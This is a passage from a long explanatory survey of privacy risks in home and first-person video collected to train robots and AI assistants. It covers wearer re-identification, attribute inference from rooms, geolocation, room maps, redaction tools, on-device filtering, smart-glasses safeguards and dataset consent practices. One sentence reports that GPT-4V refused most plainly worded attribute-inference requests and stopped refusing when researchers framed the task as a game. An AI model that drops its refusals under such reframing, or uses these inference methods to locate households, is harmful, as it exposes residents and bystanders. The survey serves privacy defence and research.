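| Another clip by the same wearer | 0.6% | 4.9% | 81.3% | 72.5% |
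| A video of the wearer from a second camera | 0.6% | 7.3% | 50.3% | 45.3% |
| Another clip from the same place | not given | 28.6% | 89.2% | not tested |

Accuracy depended mostly on training. The paper's abstract reports 70–80% accuracy in identifying the wearer even with models used without further training, but its results show about 5% for those models. An attacker therefore needs first-person videos labelled by wearer to train on, which are hard for a curious stranger to get but much easier for a company that collects such videos.

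The people in the home collection filmed in their own homes, so two clips by the same wearer probably often show the same furniture. The model may have matched the room rather than the hands, and the score does not separate the two. The difference hardly matters to the wearer, because either kind of match could link an unnamed training clip to a video they posted under their own name. However, the pool was small. Random guessing had a 0.6% chance of being right, equivalent to picking one person out of about 175, while HubEgo-100K has 12,227 contributors.

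The models also guessed the wearer's gender, race and age group, often from the hands. Always guessing the most common group would have been right 61% of the time for gender, 54% for race and 79.5% for age. The best results from off-the-shelf models were 73%, 65% and 79.6%, so the images helped them guess gender and race but barely helped with age. Paid workers chose the correct answers after looking at third-person videos of the wearers, so those answers reflect how the wearers appear to others.

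Adding third-person videos of people who resembled the wearer raised the best score for predicting the wearer's gender to 79%. The videos could help even when the software picked the wrong person, because it tended to pick someone of the same gender.

Earlier researchers had recognised camera wearers by their hand gestures and by the way the picture moves with their head, but the older datasets listed by Li and colleagues had at most 32 wearers. Neither clue is easy to remove. The robot is supposed to learn the hand movements, so a developer cannot blur them.

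### Personal details from rooms without people

A photo of a room can reveal a lot about its occupants even when none of them is in it. In *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) collected photos from Reddit, most of which showed no people. They spent about 40 hours working out what each photo revealed about the person who posted it, with web searches allowed, and dropped any answer that the person's own comments contradicted. This left 554 answers about attributes such as sex, age, income, occupation and place of residence.

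GPT-4V, the strongest model tested, got 77.6% of the answers right overall and 76.4% right for photos that showed no part of a person. It did best on sex (94.5%) and worst on income (46.3%). It named the right country of residence, or something more precise, 87% of the time, but got the city or state right only about 58% of the time.

In one of their examples, the model detected a document too small to read in an image of a kitchen and gave the coordinates for a closer crop, which showed a Colorado tax filing. Software that finds documents could have hidden it. In another, the model inferred from a Green Bay football team's logo on the wall that the occupant of a dormitory room was in Wisconsin. No list of private objects includes team logos, so redaction based on such a list would have left the logo visible.

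The test included only details that a person had already worked out, so the 77.6% is not the chance that a random living room reveals personal details about its owner. GPT-4V is also long out of date, and accuracy rose with general ability across the seven models tested, so current models would probably score higher.

### Finding the home

*Not Where You Think* (2026) tested models' ability to locate 525 ordinary photos from around the world, without metadata or obvious identifiers. Broad features of the scene mostly gave a rough location, such as a country, while precise answers, such as a street, relied more on small, distinctive local details.

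*Doxing via the Lens* (2025) lists features of residential buildings that help models find an address, including dormer windows, brick colour, balcony railings, the layout of solar panels and the direction a garage faces. A photo taken in a kitchen could show all of these on the house across the road, through the window.

Tests on street photos roughly indicate the upper end of the risk. In *VeilLens* (Jin, Li and Sun, 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro located 40% of 500 photos taken from a car in 20 European cities to within half a kilometre. A related model did so for 14.5% of 200 more varied street photos from around the world. A window seen from across a kitchen shows much less of the street and is often overexposed, so the rate for home video is probably lower still.

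Fittings in a room can help narrow down which country a photo was taken in. In *Plug to Place*, Aftab, Adams and Scanlon (2025) ran 44,630 hotel photos taken by travellers through software that finds electrical sockets and identifies their type. When the software was at least 90% confident of the type, it named one used in the photo's country 96% of the time. But countries often share socket types, and 65 use type C. Only about one photo in ten showed a socket.

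Matching a room to a known photo of it can give an exact address. Most of the research concerns hotels, because police want to find where traffickers photographed their victims. *Hotels-50K* (2019) offers more than a million images from 50,000 hotels. Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues explain in *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* (2021) that the task is hard because rooms within one hotel can look quite different, while rooms in different hotels of the same chain look alike. Aftab and colleagues describe a system that used separate models for different kinds of object and picked the right hotel out of 3,110 nearly 80% of the time. A conventional model that processed the whole image reached 60%, so furniture and fixtures seem to make a room recognisable.

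For homes, the reference photos could come from property listings and holiday rentals. *Identification of the Breach of Short-term Rental Regulations* (2022) describes software that compares indoor photos from Irish rental posts to find posts for the same house, since these often show the same kitchen, hallway or bathroom. A match requires two photos that are more than 95% similar or one that is identical. A vision-language model allows a looser comparison. *Personal Visual Memory from Explicit and Implicit Evidence* (2026), which is about assistants that remember a user's surroundings, includes a prompt for deciding whether two photos show the same private room. Its instructions are to compare fixed details such as cabinets, counters and windows, and not to match two kitchens just because both are kitchens.

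The prompt is meant for the user's own rooms, but an attacker could ask a model to compare a video frame with a listing photo the same way. The attacker would first have to find the listing. It may show the previous owner's furniture, but the tiles and windows usually stay when people move.

### Maps of rooms

Robots and headsets also turn sensor data into maps, and a map can identify a room without any picture of it. *Indoor Space Authentication by ISS-based Keypoint Extraction from 3D Point Clouds* (Yamada, Kotani and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a room's map as a login, so that someone who has lost their phone can recover an account by scanning their bedroom.

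Their software reduces a 3D scan to about 2% of its points, mostly at the corners and edges of furniture. It aligns these with an earlier scan and calculates what share of the points match. On 50 pairs of scans of the same room and 50 pairs from different rooms, it made no mistakes. An earlier method that used every point was only 98% accurate, partly because the walls of two different rectangular rooms fit each other well.

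Finding no false matches in 50 pairs of different rooms is still compatible with a false match rate of up to about 6%. That rate would be inconvenient for a login, and it would make searching a city unworkable because it would produce tens of thousands of false matches. Yamada and colleagues also have not yet tested how moving the furniture affects the results.

Simplifying the map gives only partial protection. de Guzman, Thilakarathna and Seneviratne (2020) tested this in *Conservative Plane Releasing for Spatial Privacy Protection in Mixed Reality*, using maps from Microsoft's HoloLens headset and an attacker who had earlier maps of the same spaces. They replaced the detailed surfaces with flat planes and limited how many an app could receive. With no more than 11 planes, the attacker still succeeded up to half the time. The simplified map also gives an app less information for placing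 a virtual object on a real table.

Discarding the photos and keeping only the 3D map is not safe either. *Revealing Scenes by Inverting Structure from Motion Reconstructions* (Pittaluga, Koppal and colleagues, 2019) produced recognisable colour images of indoor scenes from sparse 3D points alone. Some devices reveal a little about a room even without a map. *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design* (2022) estimated the size of a player's room from headset movements.

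Floor plans could link a map to an address, because many property listings include them. In late 2025, *C3Po* (2025) found that the best methods still could not reliably match parts of a photo to a floor plan, often because the photo showed too little of the building. *SceneAligner* (2026) partly avoids this problem by building a 3D model from several ordinary photos, then fitting a top-down view of it to the plan. *Multimodal Floorplan Encoding* (2026) aims to make drawn plans, 3D scans and readings from distance sensors directly comparable. Finding the right plan among thousands is much harder than fitting photos to a given plan, but a home video contains far more views than a handful of photos.

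### How weak clues combine

A clue that thousands of households share can still help to identify one of them. Suppose a city has 1,000,000 households. One in 50 has the same kitchen units as those in the frame, one in 200 has the same floor tiles and one in 100 has the same oven. These figures are invented. If the three features are independent, the expected number of households with all of them is:

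1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/100 = 1

The kitchen units leave 20,000 households, the tiles reduce these to 100, and the oven leaves one.

An expected count of one match still leaves the identification uncertain. The household in the video has all three features by definition, and on average about one other household would share them by chance. The probability that no other household matches is about e⁻¹, or 37%. A fourth independent clue that one household in 20 shares, such as a breed of dog, would raise that probability to about 95%.

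Real clues are seldom independent. If one developer fitted out several large estates, half of the 5,000 households with those tiles might also have the units, and half of those might have the oven. The three clues would then leave 1,250 households instead of one. But those homes would all be on a few estates, so the attacker would learn roughly where the household lives, and one clue of another kind, such as the view from a window, might be enough to identify it.

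Dependence can also make a combination rarer, because some features, such as a stairlift and a student's bunk bed, seldom occur together. If a combination is ten times rarer than independence would suggest, only 0.1 other households would be expected to match by chance, and the household is the only match about 90% of the time.

The calculation assumes that the attacker reads every clue correctly and knows which households have it. If each of the three readings is right 90% of the time, all three are right only 73% of the time, and one wrong reading can exclude the real household. Nobody has a register of which homes have which floor tiles, so for most homes an attacker would have to build one from listing photos or other videos.

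Video makes it easier to collect clues, because a camera wearer who cooks for an hour records the room from every side. *Rethinking Visual Privacy* (2026) describes earlier studies that combined signals from several images to build increasingly detailed profiles of people. *MultiPriv* (2025), which tested more than 50 vision-language models, concluded that the main source of privacy risk is the models' ability to reason about what they detect. Hiding the most obvious clue therefore gives little protection if several lesser ones remain.

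### VeilLens

VeilLens is a tool for finding and removing such clues before someone shares a photo. A vision-language model lists the clues and describes each as a specific object, such as "blue hospital wristband on a person's left wrist". It also notes what the object reveals and suggests a neutral replacement, such as a plain wristband without text. Each clue gets a severity level on a scale that *Rethinking Visual Privacy* introduced.

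| Level | What it covers | In the kitchen frame |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Things that identify a person on their own | A face, a passport |
| 2 | Things that are sensitive on their own | A bank card, a prescription, signs of a disability such as the stairlift |
| 3 | Things that become risky in combination | The church tower, signs of age or routine |
| 4 | Background that reveals little alone | The tiles, the furniture |

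The user chooses how much to reveal and can reject any edit. Grounding DINO and SAM2, the same tools that Weerasinghe and colleagues used for faces, locate and outline each object, and an image generator repaints only that area. The vision-language model then re-examines the whole photo. If the model can still infer too much, the software covers the areas it has already dealt with and searches the rest for clues it missed.

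In a test of VeilLens on 500 photos from VISPR, the average privacy risk fell from 0.31 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A vision-language model assigned these scores, so they do not measure how many people someone could identify. The target was to remove Levels 1 and 2, and about half the photos needed no editing. The median edit covered 0.18% of the picture. With the same target, VeilLens would probably repaint the stairlift but leave the tower and the tiles. A user could also ask it to remove Levels 3 and 4, but that would include most of the kitchen.

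In the location test, which used the street photos, VeilLens cut the share that Gemini 3.1 Pro placed within half a kilometre of their true location from 40.2% to 14.6%. OpenAI's general image editor, GPT-Image-2, cut it to 17.4% with a single instruction, so VeilLens's elaborate search for clues added only a little in this test. After VeilLens's edits, Gemini still placed 53% of the photos within 100 kilometres, down from 87%.

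Repeating the process gave more protection. In a separate test on 100 photos, the share located to within one kilometre fell from 29% to 13% after one round, 8% after two and 5% after three. Some clues evidently become useful to an attacker only after the stronger ones are removed.

VeilLens handles single photos, and Jin and colleagues leave video to future work. Each photo took about 1.35 minutes of graphics card time. At that rate, one card would need more than three months to process an hour of video at 30 frames a second, and the generator might paint a different replacement in each frame. The standard version also sends the unedited photo to an outside company's model. Protection was weaker with a model running on the user's own hardware. In another set of 100 street photos, an attacking model located 51% to within a kilometre before editing, 24% after editing with the local model and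 13% after editing with the outside one.

### How worried to be

Many of these inferences are unreliable, and arguably few people would bother to make them. Test results partly support this view. Off-the-shelf models recognised a wearer only about 5% of the time, could not usefully guess age, and got income wrong more often than right. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) cites tests in which models struggled to recognise specific private details, such as home addresses and card numbers.

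Inferring personal details from photos no longer takes much effort. Tömekçe and colleagues estimated that their own labelling of a set of photos cost $1,400 in working time, while GPT-4V processed the same photos in five minutes for $12. The model refused more than half of their plainly worded requests, but it stopped refusing when they presented the task as a game. At those prices, an attacker can try photos from thousands of households and pursue the few where the inference succeeds.

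The most likely attacker may also need no special motive. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) notes that app providers and their partners may want to infer personal details from videos they already hold. A company that buys home footage has many clips from each wearer, the computing power to train a matching model and perhaps the account records to check its guesses. Wrong guesses can also do harm, for example if an insurer concludes that a visitor's crutches belong to the customer.

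A stranger with one redacted clip and no reference photos would probably seldom identify the household. The risk is much higher when the viewer already has something to compare the clip with. An ex-partner who has eaten in the kitchen can recognise the room without software, and no published accuracy figure covers that case.

### Why developers keep the room

The surest way to hide the room would be to cut out everything except the hands and the plate. A robot trained on such video might learn to grip a plate, but it would not learn where people put dishwashers, how far the door swings out or what to do about a chair in the way. The video would also lose the variety between homes that developers pay for.

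Replacing each kitchen with a generated one would keep some variety, but a generated cupboard handle would have to be exactly where the hand grips it in every frame. Jin and colleagues warn that their edits can distort a photo when the private evidence is closely tied to what the user wants to keep. In a video of somebody loading a dishwasher, the objects that reveal private information are often the same ones the user wants to keep.

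A robot that loads dishwashers doesn't need the view from the window, the pictures on the wall or the magnets on the fridge, so a developer can cover them all with a solid mask. *Not Where You Think* suggests that where a blank rectangle would look odd, a few telling details can be replaced with ones that point to a different place. But the cupboards, worktops and furniture layout have to stay, and these are among the features that room-matching software relies on most.

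## Filtering on the device before upload

A picture that never leaves the device cannot reach a labeller, leak from a contractor's computer or be subpoenaed from the manufacturer. Filtering on the device is also one of the few ways to hide a whole room, since the camera can withhold every picture of a bedroom instead of uploading pictures with parts covered by grey boxes.

The drawback is that a small computer makes the decision and nobody can easily correct it. If the filter deletes a useful clip, the developer can't recover it or even find out how often this happens. Any letter the filter misses still goes to the server.

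### What a small device can run

Face detectors that work well on footage from glasses are large. EgoBlur Gen 2 has one model for faces and one for licence plates, each with about 104 million parameters and a size of roughly 400 megabytes, according to Raina and colleagues. Developers can often reduce storage from four bytes per parameter to one with little loss of accuracy, which would shrink the face model to about 100 megabytes, small enough to store on a phone.

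Speed is a bigger problem, because the face model takes 1.5 seconds per image on an ordinary processor, which is far too slow for live video. A lower-resolution camera would not help, because the software resizes every image to about the same size, and a small greyscale frame still takes 1.6 seconds. Many phones have special circuits that run such models much faster. A developer could also choose a lighter detector such as MediaPipe, but MediaPipe missed far more faces than EgoBlur in the Aria footage.

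Running a detector constantly also uses power. Suppose a pair of glasses has a one watt-hour battery and the detector draws one watt. The detector alone would empty the battery in an hour, and all that energy would turn into heat next to the wearer's temple. Power and heat are less of a problem for a robot vacuum, which has a much bigger battery and isn't worn on the body.

Training footage can wait to be filtered until the device is charging overnight, whereas someone asking an assistant about a pan on the stove wants an answer within a second or two. In eight hours, a processor that needs 1.5 seconds per image can check 19,200 images. That covers less than 11 minutes of video if the processor has to blur every frame, but 16 hours if it checks one frame every three seconds and withholds any clip that shows a face. HubEgo-100K's pipeline samples frames at about this rate, but after upload.

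### Keeping chosen rooms private

One early idea was to let people name the rooms they want to keep private. Templeman, Korayem and colleagues, in *PlaceAvoider*, tested it in 2014 for wearable cameras that take photos automatically. Their system works like this:

1. The owner photographs each room, which takes a few minutes, and marks the private ones.
2. For each new photo, the software looks for small details that match one room much better than the others, such as the corner of a picture frame. It also compares overall colours and textures, which helps with blurry photos and bare walls.
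3. It considers the photos in order. In a home with five rooms, it assumes a 96% chance that the wearer is still in the same room as in the previous photo, so one confusing photo in a bedroom sequence will probably still count as a bedroom.
4. It holds back photos from private rooms until the owner has reviewed them.

The camera still takes the picture, but apps don't receive it. This also applies to malicious apps that take photos secretly, one of the researchers' main worries.

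The researchers tested the system in three homes and two workplaces by wearing a phone that hung from the neck and took a photo about every three seconds. The software named the right room for about 65% of photos when it classified each photo alone, 89.8% when it used the whole sequence, and 82.6% when it had to decide immediately, without using later photos.

The software was least accurate in bare rooms, and in one sparsely furnished home it was right only 74.6% of the time. If it had been set to catch 90% of the private photos there, about six in ten of the photos it withheld would have been harmless. In the other two homes, it could have caught every private photo, and fewer than three in ten of the withheld photos would have been harmless.

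The full version took 18.4 seconds per photo on a server. A lighter version took about 1.5 seconds, but its accuracy in two of the locations fell from 99.9% to 90.5%. Templeman and colleagues suggested running the full version on a cloud service, but this would mean uploading private photos, such as those of a bedroom, before the system could identify them.

These numbers are now mostly out of date, since current models recognise places much better. But the researchers suspected that some errors came from photos taken through a doorway, which showed little of the room, and such photos will be hard for better models too.

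Many robot vacuums let the owner draw a no-go zone on a map. The robot stays out of the zone, but its camera can still capture what is inside through an open doorway. A robot that tracks its position and camera direction could also black out the part of each image that shows the zone, which would be closer to what the owner probably wanted.

A schedule can keep the robot on its dock while children are at home, but the robot may still capture a letter left on the floor when it runs. Scheduling also doesn't work for a robot meant to help someone cook, because it has to run while that person is there.

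Glasses can use location instead of a map to limit what their cameras can do in certain places. Google has looked at this, but a wearer might get around the limits by putting their phone in airplane mode, a Google product manager said in KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* (2026). The feature would also require Google to handle location data, which raises its own privacy concerns.

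### Closing a shutter

Private moments also happen in ordinary rooms, for example when somebody opens their banking app at the kitchen table. For *PrivacEye* (2018), Steil, Koelle and colleagues built a headset that covers its own camera at such moments. Software examines the camera's picture and the wearer's eye movements, which a second camera records, and closes a mechanical shutter if the situation looks private. The closed shutter blocks the first camera, so the software then relies on changes in eye movement that suggest it is safe to reopen.

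In the final version of the study, from 2019, 17 students labelled about 70 hours of their own recordings from a university campus, rating how appropriate a camera was at each moment on a scale of 1 to 7. The researchers counted moments rated 1 or 2 as private. When trained on a student's other recordings, the system was right about 73% of the time. For students whose recordings it had not trained on, it did no better than always guessing the more common answer. People in similar situations gave different ratings, so a system like this would have to learn each wearer's preferences.

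The 73% counts correct decisions of both kinds, so it does not measure the share of private moments the shutter missed. The system did poorly on password entry, which lasts only a few seconds. Steil and colleagues reported that it also needed a laptop in a backpack, and that an early version needed at least 200 seconds of eye data before it could reopen the shutter at the start of a recording. They thought a consumer product should be more than 90% accurate. Image models are much better now, but eye tracking also poses a privacy risk because eye movements can reveal a person's age, gender or health.

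The shutter was more successful than the software that controlled it. All 12 interviewees liked being able to tell whether the camera was on, and seven felt safer than with existing smart glasses. Several pointed out that a hacker can't see through a closed shutter.

### Cameras that cannot show a face

Researchers have also designed cameras that never form a readable image of a face. The simplest design uses very few pixels. On a sensor 64 pixels wide, a visitor's face that takes up a twentieth of the picture's width is about three pixels across. The wearer's hand is closer and might be 13 pixels across, enough to show where it is but hardly what the fingers are doing. Low resolution also leaves faces open to the same matching attacks as pixelation.

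Other designs use a lens that blurs the light before it reaches the sensor, and a model learns to recognize body positions from the blurred picture. The device never holds a clear version. However, a fixed lens blurs every picture in much the same way, and Mahloujifar and colleagues showed how well software can undo a blur when the exact blurring process is known.

A thermal camera can find people by their body heat, so the device can blank out the same part of the ordinary image before saving it. This works in a dark hallway and on someone whose back is turned. On a wearable camera, it would also blank out the wearer's hands, which are also warm, and it would leave personal details visible on objects such as an envelope. Thermal cameras therefore suit a robot vacuum, which has to avoid people without recognising them, better than a company that collects videos of people washing up, in which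 the hands must be visible.

### What Google and Meta do

On 12 November 2026, Google announced privacy protections for its first glasses with Gemini, its AI assistant. The glasses go on sale on 10 December. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) lists face redaction, indicator lights and encryption among the protections.

When a wearer asks Gemini about something in view, the system is supposed to hide bystanders' faces before Gemini receives the picture, but it leaves faces visible in photos and videos that the wearer saves, KSL reported. Google's promise covers only faces, so a bank statement or a prescription on the table would presumably still reach Gemini. The promise also does not specify whether the glasses, the phone or a server hides the faces, and if a server does it, the original picture leaves the home before the faces are hidden.

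Google encrypts data stored on its smart glasses and data sent to the phone or cloud. This stops a thief or an eavesdropper from viewing the pictures, but Google's systems still have to decrypt them to answer the wearer's question. Google says it does not use these pictures for AI training or advertising. Private AI Compute, its more secure system for processing personal data, does not yet work with the glasses, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*.

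Meta's glasses handle pictures for the assistant differently, mainly because Meta trains on them.

| | Google's glasses | Meta's glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Faces in pictures for the assistant | Hidden before Gemini receives the picture | Blurred before contractors see the picture, though workers reported failures |
| Training on those pictures | No | Yes, unless the wearer opts out |
| Photos and videos the wearer saves | Faces stay visible | Stay on the device unless the wearer shares them or turns on cloud storage |
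| Recording light | On for saved photos and videos | On for saved photos and videos; off for the assistant on newer models |
| If someone covers the light | Glasses should stop capturing | Glasses should stop capturing, but until August 2026 they checked only at the start |

Google's approach looks better for bystanders at home because redaction happens earlier and no labeller needs the pictures for training. But nobody outside the company has yet tested it on glasses that people can buy. Pogorelec calls face redaction and tamper detection "design intentions" and advises testing them before allowing the glasses in a room with sensitive material.

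Google also requires wearers to agree not to record people without permission, and it may disable the glasses of anyone who breaks the terms. The risk of losing the use of glasses that cost at least $395 could deter some wearers, but Google would first have to find out that someone had broken the terms at home.

### Whether a recording light protects bystanders

A light helps only if the bystander notices it, knows what it means and can do something about it.

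Many people doubt that bystanders will notice recording lights. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in China. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers thought the lights were sufficient. About four in ten in each group said the lights were too small and easy to overlook, and more than a third said they were hard to see in bright surroundings. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025) reports that users of Meta's glasses made similar complaints in YouTube videos and said that people expect a recording light to be red, not white.

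These are opinions, and measurements of how often people notice the light are hard to find. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) points out that a two-week diary study collected wearers' accounts of bystanders but did not directly measure how many bystanders noticed the recording. The light may be easier to notice in a kitchen than on a sunny street, since people stand closer and the room is darker, but a flatmate facing the sink still won't see it.

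Bystanders who notice the light may not understand it. In the Chinese survey, 37.5% of bystanders said the light would mean nothing to people who did not know the glasses. Everyone surveyed had just seen pictures showing where the light was and read an explanation of it, so visitors without that preparation would probably understand it less well. France's data protection authority, CNIL, concluded in *Smart glasses* (2026) that the lights have a limited range, appear insufficient and are missing for some uses.

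There also seem to be no published figures on how often wearers cover the light. Some people clearly want to, because Meta has acted against paid services that remove the light (Sweezy, 2026, *Meta Smart Glasses Update Targets Privacy LED Tampering To Thwart Secret Recordings*). In a privacy Q&A in July 2026, Meta said it would disable the camera if someone tampered with the light (Moon, 2026, *Meta says it will disable the camera on its glasses*). The promise covers second-generation glasses (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta addresses LED tampering on its AI glasses*).

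The glasses checked the recording light only when a recording began, so a wearer could start filming and then cover the light. Meta was rolling out a fix in late August, according to *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (Schenck, 2026).

A physical shutter avoids some of these problems. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) reports that people in an earlier study by Koelle and colleagues strongly preferred shutters to lights because a covered lens visibly cannot record. In the Chinese survey, 71.7% of bystanders and 58.6% of wearers supported sound alerts, though a continuous beep would be irritating during an hour of cooking.

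Even if everybody noticed the light, they would learn only that the camera was recording. Juston Payne, the Google product manager, told CNN that such a warning can leave people thinking, "What am I meant to do now?" Depending on the situation, between 26% and 51% of bystanders in the survey said they would ask the wearer to stop, and more than half said they would avoid the camera, but a cleaner working in a client's kitchen can't easily do either.

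### Why developers want the original footage

Filtering on the device removes options that a developer would have with the original footage. They could later run a better face detector on the original to find faces an earlier one missed, or use it to train models for purposes they had not thought of when they collected it. If the filter blurs every face, a developer who later wants a robot to judge where people are looking has to collect new footage.

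Filtering images before upload also makes the filter harder to improve. A developer needs pictures of half-hidden letters to train a detector to find them, but if the device deletes those pictures, the developer receives only the ones the filter missed.

This may explain why Google can promise earlier redaction than Meta. An assistant can usually suggest a recipe without knowing who is standing beside the ingredients, and Google says it does not train on the pictures. For robot training, the *HABIT* results suggest that hiding faces does little harm, so developers have little reason to upload unblurred faces, but more reason to keep hands, objects and furniture visible because they cannot predict which details a later model will need.

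### Sending less than the picture

A device can instead extract what the developer needs and discard the picture. Templeman and colleagues describe DARKLY, an early system that gives an app only selected facts about an image, such as the number of faces in it. An app can use that count to dim the screen when a visitor looks over the user's shoulder, but such facts provide far too little information to train a robot.

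Hand and body positions are more useful for training. A common format marks 21 points on each hand, so two hands in three dimensions take 126 numbers per frame, compared with about two million pixels in a high-definition picture. The upload contains no letters or faces, but it also leaves out objects such as a plate or dishwasher, so the developer would have to send some description of them. The movements can still help to identify the wearer, since earlier researchers recognised people by their gestures.

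Features, the numbers that a model calculates from an image partway through its work, keep more of the scene. A developer can train another model on them without having the picture. They can contain enough information to rebuild a recognisable image, even though they look meaningless to a person. Pittaluga and colleagues produced colour pictures of rooms from much sparser data, and Templeman and colleagues warned that sharing even an abstract model of a room might reveal private details. Features may also become useless if the developer replaces the model that produced them.

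Sending pictures only when something goes wrong keeps most of the footage at home. If a robot fails at 2% of its tasks and uploads only those clips, the other 98% stay on the device. But the uploaded clips are unlikely to be typical, because robots tend to fail in cluttered or unfamiliar scenes, such as a table covered in post or a kitchen where a toddler has just walked in. The developer therefore still needs to redact the clips before uploading them.

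## Consent, release and deletion in training datasets

Once footage leaves the device, the team that runs the dataset decides whose permission to ask for, what to cut before publication and how to respond to deletion requests. A visitor who was filmed in the home depends on these decisions. Research teams usually describe these decisions in their papers, so their practices are easier to compare than those of companies that keep their footage private.

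### Ego4D

Ego4D contains 3,670 hours of first-person video recorded by 931 people in nine countries, and many later projects have followed its approach. As Grauman, Westbury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ego4D*, universities collected most of the footage, each under its own research rules. Participants could withdraw at any time and review and redact their own video.

The project divided its footage by whether the people in it had agreed to show their faces and voices. In one part, everybody in an indoor scene had agreed, so the faces stay visible. This part includes 400 hours that Facebook filmed in staged apartments and shops, with invented bills and emails. The rest, which is most of the dataset, had no such agreement, and reviewers at the universities screened it by hand. Software found the faces and number plates, and the reviewers corrected its mistakes and marked other private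 details, such as written addresses, phone screens and tattoos. At the University of Bristol, whose participants filmed cooking and laundry as well as cycling and sport, 36% of the videos needed redaction.

The universities treated bystanders and households differently. Indiana University asked participants to film in a part of the home without identifying details and to avoid filming anyone who had not signed up. Within a few days, it sent each participant the video from their camera and asked what to blur or remove. This is probably the best check in the project, because a resident can recognize sensitive items that a student reviewer would miss, such as a blue folder that came from a fertility clinic. But participants received only their own camera's video, so anyone who appeared in a flatmate's recording had to rely on the flatmate to request changes.

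The University of Minnesota inspected "every second of video" for information such as credit card numbers. Its ethics board waived the consent requirement for bystanders filmed in public, while the other universities had to redact such bystanders. A bystander therefore cannot infer much about how a project will treat them from an ethics board's approval.

Checking 500 hours of video took Carnegie Mellon University 780 hours: 250 for a first look, 115 to remove false positives, 115 to search for missed items, 50 to mark them and 250 for a final review. At that rate, HubEgo-100K's 10,124 hours would take about 15,800 hours, or eight people working for a year. Most of Carnegie Mellon's footage showed tradespeople such as carpenters and mechanics, so the figure for homes could be higher or lower.

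### Who has to agree

Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) recorded the footage for *SuperMemory-VQA*, a test of whether AI assistants can remember a wearer's day, in a rented Airbnb rather than in participants' homes, which avoided most household bystanders. Ten participants cooked, cleaned and played games there under code names. The release includes 3D maps of the rooms, which would be a much bigger risk if they showed a participant's own flat.

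Participants had to agree to public release of the processed videos, and the team told them that they might still be identifiable after processing. These terms were clearer than what iRobot's testers were told, though they excluded people who were willing to help the researchers but didn't want strangers to download the videos.

Ego-OSCAR filmed in real homes in India, with consent from the 25 people wearing the cameras and permission from the owner of each space. An owner can reasonably allow filming in a kitchen, but that permission does not show whether a tenant, a cleaner or a visiting cousin would have wanted to be filmed. Palanisamy and colleagues acknowledge that such people appear in the footage.

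EgoTools reports that it did not seek formal ethics approval. Its footage was filmed in kitchens, workshops and living spaces at universities and research sites in Asia, where participants' children are less likely to be filmed by accident. Participants gave informed consent and were not paid. The data collectors were undergraduate and graduate students, but nobody independent asked whether students felt free to refuse a project run by their own department, as an ethics board normally would.

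HubEgo-100K comes from a company, Hub Labs. When answering a standard question about ethical review, the company said that the collection was not "an institutional human-subjects study". Contributors agreed to the use of their recordings for training and evaluating AI and robots. The company does not describe asking anyone else in the home for consent, and relies on software to remove them from the recordings.

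### Who checks the footage

SuperMemory-VQA has the strictest rule for visitors. If a non-consenting person's face appears in an indoor recording, the team removes the whole segment. Outdoors, the team blurs passers-by and removes any conversation with them. EgoBlur and vision-language models scan for faces, name tags and account details on screens. People then check the results, which is realistic for 52.9 hours of video.

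Ego-OSCAR automatically blurs faces and screens in ten times as much footage, and its paper describes no human check of the result. Its other quality checks test whether the files play and whether hands are visible. A face that the detector misses can therefore end up in the public release, as can a letter or a pill bottle, because the software doesn't detect either.

The company behind HubEgo-100K cuts flagged frames instead of blurring them. Human decisions, where they exist, override the software's, but Amirian and colleagues do not report how much of the footage people watched. The company also removes recordings of care tasks performed on another person and recordings in which faces fill much of the picture.

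| Dataset | Who consents | Who reviews the footage | What the team hides or removes | Human check | Audio | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego4D | Wearers; everyone in view where faces stay visible | University staff; participants at some sites | Faces, plates, addresses, screens, tattoos | Yes | In part of the dataset | Signed Ego4D agreement |
| SuperMemory-VQA | All ten participants | Software, then researchers | Indoor segments with a non-consenting face; other faces; private text | Yes | Withheld; edited transcripts instead | CC BY-NC (non-commercial) |
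| Ego-OSCAR | Wearers and the owner of the space | Software | Faces and screens | None described | No microphone in the parts list | "Permissive" |
| EgoTools | Participants | Project team, before release | Sensitive or accidental material judged unsuitable | Method not specified | In the video clips; spoken narrations only if cleared | Research use only |
| HubEgo-100K | Contributors | Vision-language models | Frames with children, others' faces or private text | Only for some footage | Removed | CC BY 4.0 (commercial use allowed) |

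Removing sound protects people whom a face detector would miss, such as a flatmate heard reading out a card number in the next room. SuperMemory-VQA's transcripts keep the conversation without the voices, but someone then has to find every private remark in the text.

### Licences and restricted access

A licence limits what honest users do with a dataset after they download it. Meta's *Dataset License Agreement* for a collection of everyday activities filmed with its Aria glasses allows only non-commercial research in listed fields, such as action recognition. HubEgo-100K's licence allows any use, including commercial use, with credit. Applicants enter a name, an organisation and an intended purpose on an access form, but approval is automatic. EgoTools falls between the two, as its organisers state that the dataset is not intended for identifying participants or for surveillance, which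 gives them grounds to object if they discover such use.

Psychologists who study infants have used stronger controls for years, because their cameras record small children at home. SAYCam (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) recorded three children who wore head cameras for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. BabyView (Long, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) began with 493 hours of video from children aged 6 months to 5 years, at home and in a preschool. Blurring every face in such footage would defeat much of its purpose, since researchers want to know how often babies see faces and whose.

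Both projects share video through Databrary, an online library for researchers. A researcher's institution must sign an agreement and take responsibility for the researcher, and students work under an approved supervisor. Permission to share a recording with approved researchers is separate from permission to show excerpts more widely, so a mother can let a laboratory analyse a bath-time video but keep it out of lectures. BabyView's families can also withhold recordings before outside researchers receive them.

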